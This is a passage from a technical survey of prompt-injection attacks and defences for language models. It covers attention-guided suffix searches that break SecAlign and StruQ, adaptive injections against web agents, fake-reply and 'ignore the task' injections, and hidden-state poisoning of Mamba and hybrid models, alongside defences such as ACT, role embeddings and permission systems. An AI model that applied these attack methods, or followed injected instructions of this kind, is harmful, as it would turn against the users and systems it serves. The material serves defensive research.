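ASTRA first searches for tokens that draw attention to the injected instruction, concentrating on the heads where changes in attention affect the target output most. It then uses those tokens as the starting point for an ordinary GCG search. Attention gives the first search a more gradual measure of progress. If the instruction's share of a head's attention rises from 2% to 10%, the attack is closer to its goal even though the answer hasn't changed yet. Directing attention to the injected instruction may also be easier than forcing an output from scratch, because the model can already follow instructions.

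The table gives success rates against models that SecAlign's developers trained. Both attacks ran for the same number of search steps and could change the same number of tokens.

| Attack tokens | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: ASTRA | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
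| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The paper's headline figures, 75% for Mistral and 57% for Llama-3, come from different rows. SecAlign's own tests allowed attacks of 20 tokens. At that length, ASTRA succeeded on only 20% of the Llama-3 examples, but with 25 tokens the rate nearly tripled. Testing a defence against only one attack length can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

StruQ was weaker. On the Mistral model, GCG broke 28 of 40 examples, and ASTRA broke 10 of the remaining 12. On Llama-3, GCG broke 23, and ASTRA broke 8 of the remaining 17.

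With only 40 examples, the estimates are rough, and a result of 57.5% is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 71%. The researchers drew 50 examples at random but left out ten because their hardware couldn't run the attack on them. GCG also did better here than in SecAlign's original tests, even with 20 tokens. The starting texts may explain the difference, or the 40 examples may have been easier to attack than the full set.

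The attack assumes that the attacker has full access to the model's weights and knows the entire prompt, including the user's instruction. This is often unrealistic, according to the paper. The results therefore show that the training doesn't guarantee security, but they don't show how often a typical attacker would succeed. However, TopicAttack, which needs neither the weights nor the user's question, usually beat SecAlign on one Llama model but almost never on another.

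### Training the activations

Reasoning models make this kind of training more expensive. Teaching them the correct output means training on hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens for every example. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train the internal vectors instead. Their method, ACT, runs the original model on a clean prompt and the model in training on an attacked version of it. It then minimises the distance between their vectors at the tokens both prompts end with:

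L = Σₗ Σₜ ‖hₗₜ(attacked) − h⁰ₗₜ(clean)‖²

where hₗₜ is the vector at layer l and token t in the model in training, and h⁰ₗₜ is the corresponding vector in the original model. The shared ending is typically about six tokens of the chat template, just before the model starts to reason. These are the positions where GCG suffixes have most of their effect and where Hijacking Suppression damps the strongest contributions.

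If the vectors matched exactly at every layer, the model would assign the same probabilities to its first output token as it does without the injection, but later tokens could still attend to the injected text directly. In practice the match is approximate, and the model learns it from a limited set of attacks. ACT therefore makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out, and the same is true of the training that spreads refusal over more heads.

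Shah and colleagues compared ACT with BCT, which trains the model to give the same reasoning and answer on an attacked prompt as it gave on the clean one. Both methods cut the success rate of fixed injections to nearly zero on two Qwen3 models and Gemma-4-E4B-it, but worked less well on Phi-4-reasoning. The models mostly kept their general ability. ACT resisted attacks better than BCT but reduced general ability somewhat more, while BCT badly damaged Phi-4-reasoning's performance on clean tasks.

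### Building the separation into the model

Delimiters mark only the boundaries between instructions and data, so the first layer receives a token in the middle of a long document just as it would if the token were in the system prompt. Changes to the architecture can label every token with its source.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2025) does this with role embeddings, which are learned vectors, one for each role. The model adds the role's vector to the token's usual one:

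x = e(token) + r(role)

In the first layer, ignoring normalisation, a query q then has the dot product q · (e W_K) + q · (r W_K) with the token's key. The second term is the same for every data token. If training makes it lower the logit by 3, each data token keeps about 5% of its former weight relative to the instruction. Like attention steering, this has the weakness that it penalises genuine data and injected instructions equally. But the label also enters the residual stream with the token, so later layers can learn to use a command in the data as information without obeying it.

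ASIDE (2025) separates instructions from data by rotating the vectors of data tokens. It groups the numbers in a vector into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original, and their dot product is zero. The network therefore receives a different vector for the same word depending on whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. Developers still need to train the model to use this difference.

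Both methods remove an assumption behind the proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, but that doesn't make a model safe, because the model can still follow instructions in text that is clearly labelled as data.

Attention masks can separate instructions from data more strictly, because masked attention weights are exactly zero however the attacker words the injection. For example, an assistant may have to choose between searching a calendar and sending an email. If the positions where it makes this choice can't attend to the outside document in any layer, directly or through other tokens, the document can't affect the choice.

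| Change | What it guarantees | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved delimiters with a filter | Data can't contain a genuine delimiter, if the filter works | To ignore instructions in the data section |
| Role embeddings | Text can't change its own label, if the software assigns roles correctly | To treat the labels differently |
| Rotated embeddings | The same | To treat the rotated vectors as data |
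| Attention mask | No influence along the blocked paths | To do the task without those paths |

An attention mask can guarantee protection only for decisions that don't need the data. To summarise a document, the model has to read it, so an injected sentence can affect the summary. The document may also influence anything the model writes after reading it, so a mask that protects a later decision would have to block that text as well.

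### Testing defences against adapted attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should judge defences by attacks designed to defeat them. Testing against a fixed collection of attacks shows only that a defence stops attacks its developers already know. The next table compares fixed and adapted attacks in the studies above.

| Defence and model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
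|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | about 0% | 75% |
| BASIS, Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 24% |
| BCT, GPT-OSS-20B | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| ACT, GPT-OSS-20B | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| PISanitizer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0–4% | 0–4% |

The columns are not always comparable. For BCT and ACT, the fixed and adapted attacks come from different benchmarks. The BASIS figure is from the worst of four adapted tests, in which 12 of 50 attacks both fooled the model and passed the detector. The other three produced no successes. All four tests gave the attacker access to the detector's scores and used a single task and prompt template.

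Testing with fixed attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT looked much safer than ACT against fixed attacks. When Shah and colleagues trained an attacking model against each defended version, ACT did better than BCT on four of the five models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Neither defence withstood the trained attacks on Gemma-4-E4B-it, although both had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that model.

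PISanitizer is the exception in the table. It gives the attacker conflicting goals, because an injection has to make the main model follow it without drawing much attention from a second model that is prompted to follow it. Geng and colleagues tested their own defence against four handwritten attacks and two optimised ones. The six attacks succeeded in 35% to 82% of attempts without the defence and in at most 4% with it.

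That is encouraging, but SecAlign also seemed to resist optimised attacks until an independent team tried a better objective. Geng and colleagues used a GCG search to optimise their attacks and found it hard to satisfy both goals at once. The conflict between the goals may be a real obstacle, or the search may have been too weak to find the right tokens. A new attack by an independent team would be better evidence than more tests with the same search.

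An attacker doesn't need the model's weights to adapt. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real websites and tested them on web-browsing agents. When an injection failed, an automated attacker revised it based on what the agent had done. The revised injections succeeded in 78.79% of cases on average. Some attacks that had originally worked on only a few per cent of tasks reached up to 95.41%. These rates are for an attacker who can observe the agent and try again, as a website owner could with a private copy of the same agent.

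### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can also plan for some injections to succeed by limiting the damage they can do. If an assistant that summarises emails has no permission to send them, an injection can falsify the summary but can't make the assistant forward the mailbox to a stranger. Ordinary software enforces this restriction, so the protection doesn't depend on what the model attends to.

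Permissions are harder to set when a task requires a risky action. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses the user's request to work out which steps the agent should take and how information should pass between them. It then enforces security policies on those steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the meeting notes to Ana. The software can fix the steps before the agent opens the notes: find the notes, look up Ana's address, and send the message. A command hidden in the notes can't add a recipient if the policy accepts only an address from the user's contact list.

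Geng and colleagues point out that such systems don't suit every task and that good policies are hard to write. Answering a question about a document involves no dangerous step to block, so a false answer passes every check. Some tasks also depend on what the agent finds along the way. If a user asks it to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, the software can't plan those steps in advance.

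The text of a bill alone doesn't show whether its request for payment is legitimate. PISanitizer may delete a legitimate request because it looks like any other instruction. A policy can help by having the agent keep the request but ask for the user's approval before paying an account for the first time. The user can then compare the account number with an earlier bill or ask the company. If users approve payments without checking, a successful injection can still cost them money.

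## Whether recurrent and hybrid models resist the same attacks

The defences described so far keep the Transformer and change its training, inputs or permissions. A more drastic option is to replace it with a network that moves information between tokens without attention. If these attacks depend on attention, such a network should resist them.

### Misleading text before Transformers

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested 16 systems, most of them recurrent, that answer questions about a paragraph. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. To write it, a program changed key words in the question and combined the altered question with a false answer of the right type to form a statement. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution led to a sentence about NBC and foreign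 distribution. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer.

The average F1 score, which here measures word overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the attacker could try up to five sentences per question and keep the most harmful. A single random sentence, chosen without access to the system, still lowered the average to about 47, while human readers lost only 3.4 points.

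Many of the systems also used attention to match the question with the paragraph, so these results don't show that recurrent networks fail without attention. The simplest of the 16 was a logistic regression with neither recurrence nor attention. Its score fell from 50.4 to 23.2, a loss of 54%, compared with 52% for the average system. A sentence that shares many words with the question can apparently mislead any system that relies on matching words.

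In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They searched for one short trigger that works on every review, using gradients to choose replacement tokens, much as GCG later did. Adding one word to the start of positive reviews cut accuracy from 86.2% to 46%, three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten cut it to 13%. Optimised gibberish therefore worked on a recurrent classifier years before anyone used it to jailbreak chatbots.

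Another experiment by Wallace and colleagues suggests that the training data is one cause. Models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers took pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the first and added a single negative word to the second. Accuracy fell from 89% to below 1%, both in a model that combines LSTMs with attention and in one that uses attention without recurrence. In the training data, that word had the strongest association with contradiction, so both models had learned the same shortcut.

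### How text can overwrite a fixed-size state

State-space models such as Mamba bring recurrence back in a form that suits modern hardware. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. For one number in the state, the update is

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ, with aₜ = exp(Δₜ A)

Here xₜ comes from the current token, A is a learned negative number, and Δₜ is a positive number that the layer computes from that token. The factor aₜ therefore lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state remains after the token, from almost all of it when Δₜ is small to very little when Δₜ is large.

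Unlike an LSTM's gates, aₜ depends only on the current token's vector and not on the previous state, so a layer can calculate all these factors at once. Two updates also combine into one of the same form:

h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Software can process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds by merging neighbouring steps in pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) describes how these models train in parallel like Transformers but generate text like recurrent networks. A model can therefore train in parallel without using attention, and only attention makes tokens compete for weights.

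A fixed-size state has a weakness of its own. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, show that a short text can overwrite it. Suppose every token in the text keeps at most a share ρ of the state. After L tokens, at most ρᴸ of the old state is left. If the old state has length H and the last token adds a vector of length m, the new content outweighs the old once

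L > ln(H/m) / (−ln ρ)

With H = 10, m = 1 and ρ = 0.5, four tokens are enough. In a Transformer, an attack that draws attention weight away from an instruction leaves the instruction's keys and values in place, so a later token with a different query can still attend to it. A Mamba layer has only its state, so a later token can't recover what the attack erased.

The inequality also covers ordinary forgetting. At ρ = 0.999, the old content stops outweighing the new after about 2,300 tokens of any kind. The attack needs short texts with a much smaller ρ, and the proof doesn't show that such texts exist for a trained model. However, a search found strings of six tokens after which the state of Mamba's first layer pointed in almost the same direction whether or not a scientific abstract had come before them.

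### Tests on Mamba and its hybrids

Le Mercier and colleagues measured the damage by giving models an abstract, a trigger text, up to six other abstracts and two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The seven handwritten triggers imitated an instruction to forget, a system message or a reply from the assistant. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means every answer was right.

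| Model | Type | No trigger | With the seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 0.24 | 0.02–0.20 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.03 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | State-space | 0.12 | 0.06–0.27 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 0.89 | 0.68–1.00 |

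The prompts for Mamba-2 and Nemotron also contained a reminder to remember the first abstract.

Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B are well matched, with the same size and training data, but Pythia was barely better than guessing before the attack, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Mamba's average score fell by 62%, which corresponds to a modest drop in accuracy. It answered 61.5% of questions correctly without a trigger. Five of the seven triggers lowered that by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two had no significant effect.

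SmolLM3-3B's performance had plenty of room to fall and did not, but the model is also instruction-tuned, unlike Mamba. Jamba did just as well, although seven eighths of its blocks are Mamba blocks. Its attention layers may have recovered the information that the Mamba blocks lost, or a more capable, instruction-tuned model may simply be harder to confuse. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size that could help test which explanation is right.

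Overwriting the state also only partly explains the wrong answers. Most triggers optimised to overwrite the first layer's state did less harm than the handwritten ones. In the middle layers, however, the length of the output vectors just after a trigger closely tracked the damage, with a correlation of −0.97 in one layer. Triggers optimised to increase that length worked better. The team therefore proposes that the trigger first saturates the state and the disturbance then grows in the middle of the network.

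Only one trigger made Jamba collapse, and it contained the end-of-document token. The paper's abstract contrasts Jamba's collapse with the resistance of pure Transformers, but the same trigger also reduced Pythia's score to zero. In training, unrelated text usually follows this token, so models of either type may learn to ignore everything before it.

The team's best evidence on hybrids comes from prompt injection tests. The table gives the attack success value, from 0 to 1, averaged over tests from Open-Prompt-Injection.

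| Attack | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected task alone | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| With a fake reply | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| With an order to ignore the task | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Combined attack | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Fake replies, which accounted for most of the effect against Mamba, raised injection success by 46% in both Jamba and the larger Llama, so a pure Transformer can show the same relative increase as Jamba without any recurrent state to poison. Le Mercier and colleagues compare the top and bottom rows and conclude that state poisoning makes injections more effective in Jamba. But the larger Llama's low value in the bottom row comes from the order to ignore the task, which backfired on that model.

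Detection doesn't require attention either. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a detector that runs a document through Mamba and classifies each token from the vectors that Mamba's blocks produce. On résumés with and without triggers, the detector reached an F1 score of 99.3% for whole documents, and 91.6% on average for triggers with a structure absent from its training data. The training and test data contained only 15 different triggers, so real attackers' texts could be harder to detect.

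### Attention in only some layers

Pure state-space models are worse than Transformers at finding exact details in a long prompt, so developers often combine them with attention. In one test in *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids with an attention block after every one to three state-space blocks beat a pure Transformer. But tokens in the attention blocks again compete for attention weight, so a hybrid may have the weaknesses of both designs.

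Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models Gupta and Tembey used to test Attention Tracker, is a hybrid of this general kind. It has full attention maps only at every fourth layer, from layer 3 to layer 39. An attention-based detector can't track how information moves between tokens in the other layers. Attention Tracker still separated successful injections well from benign prompts, so ten layers were enough for that test. An attack designed to work mainly through the other layers could be harder to detect.

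Hybrids also complicate other methods that rely on attention being the only path between tokens. An attention mask can stop later tokens from reading a malicious document directly, but a recurrent layer may still carry the document's content forward in its state. To guarantee separation, the software would have to keep the document out of that state too. Attention knockout has the same problem, because information can still pass through the recurrent layers when every attention path is blocked.

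Gated attention is a smaller change to the Transformer. It multiplies a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token:

output for token i = g(xᵢ) × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

When a head has no useful output, it can close its gate instead of directing its weight to an attention sink. This reduces sinks and should weaken attacks that depend on them, such as long runs of a repeated token. But the gate acts after the softmax and scales every token's contribution equally, so if an attacker's tokens supply 81% of a head's attention, they still supply 81% after gating. Training might teach a model to close the gate when a head carries suspicious content. Researchers could test this by attacking two models that differ only in the gate.

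### Three possible causes

Three properties could explain the attacks: tokens compete for attention through softmax, instructions and data share one channel, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A Mamba-based assistant lacks the softmax competition, but it also reads the user's request and a web page as one sequence, and it can be trained in the same way.

Results on agents suggest that training strongly affects how vulnerable a model is to prompt injection. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) has a model write its own tasks and injections. It then trains the model so that, when an injection is present, its next-token probabilities match those of the original model without the injection. The table shows attack success in per cent, before and after this training.

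| Benchmark | Gemma-4-12B (Transformer) | Nemotron-3-Nano (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.5 → 1.0 | 11.7 → 0.5 |
| AgentDyn | 53.4 → 1.6 | 17.6 → 1.9 |
| InjecAgent | 1.0 → 0.0 | 26.7 → 3.5 |

Before training, the hybrid looks safer on two benchmarks and much less safe on the third, so these figures don't show that either architecture is safer. They also reflect the models' ability, since an agent that often fails at the user's task may also fail at the attacker's. Nemotron completed only 48.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% for Gemma.

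Attack success fell steeply in both models, even though the training left the shared channel and the attention formula unchanged. Dhouib and colleagues used only attacks written independently of the defended model. Softmax competition may matter more when an attacker adapts to that model. ASTRA, for example, used attention to find injections that worked on models trained with SecAlign.

The causes therefore differ between attacks:

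| Attack | What it mainly depends on | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens that create sinks | Softmax attention | Loses its known mechanism |
| Optimised suffixes | Learned weaknesses, reached through attention in Transformers | Similar triggers fooled an LSTM |
| Prompt injection | A shared channel and instruction training | Should still be possible |
| Distracting sentences | Shortcuts such as word matching | Misled a logistic regression |
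| State poisoning | A fixed-size state | Lowered Mamba's accuracy |

The entry for prompt injection is an inference, because Jamba and Nemotron both contain attention layers. Testing it properly requires models that differ only in architecture. *Priming* (2026) approximates this by converting trained Transformers into hybrids with less than 0.5% of the original training tokens. Its 8- and 32-billion-parameter hybrids match or exceed their source models on reasoning tests, so differences in ability are less likely to distort the comparison.

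Researchers could convert one Transformer into several hybrids with progressively fewer attention layers, give the original the same extra training, and test each version with fixed injections and a newly optimised attack. If softmax competition is the main reason the attacks work, they should succeed less often on versions with fewer attention layers. If the shared channel and instruction training matter more, the success rate should stay about the same.
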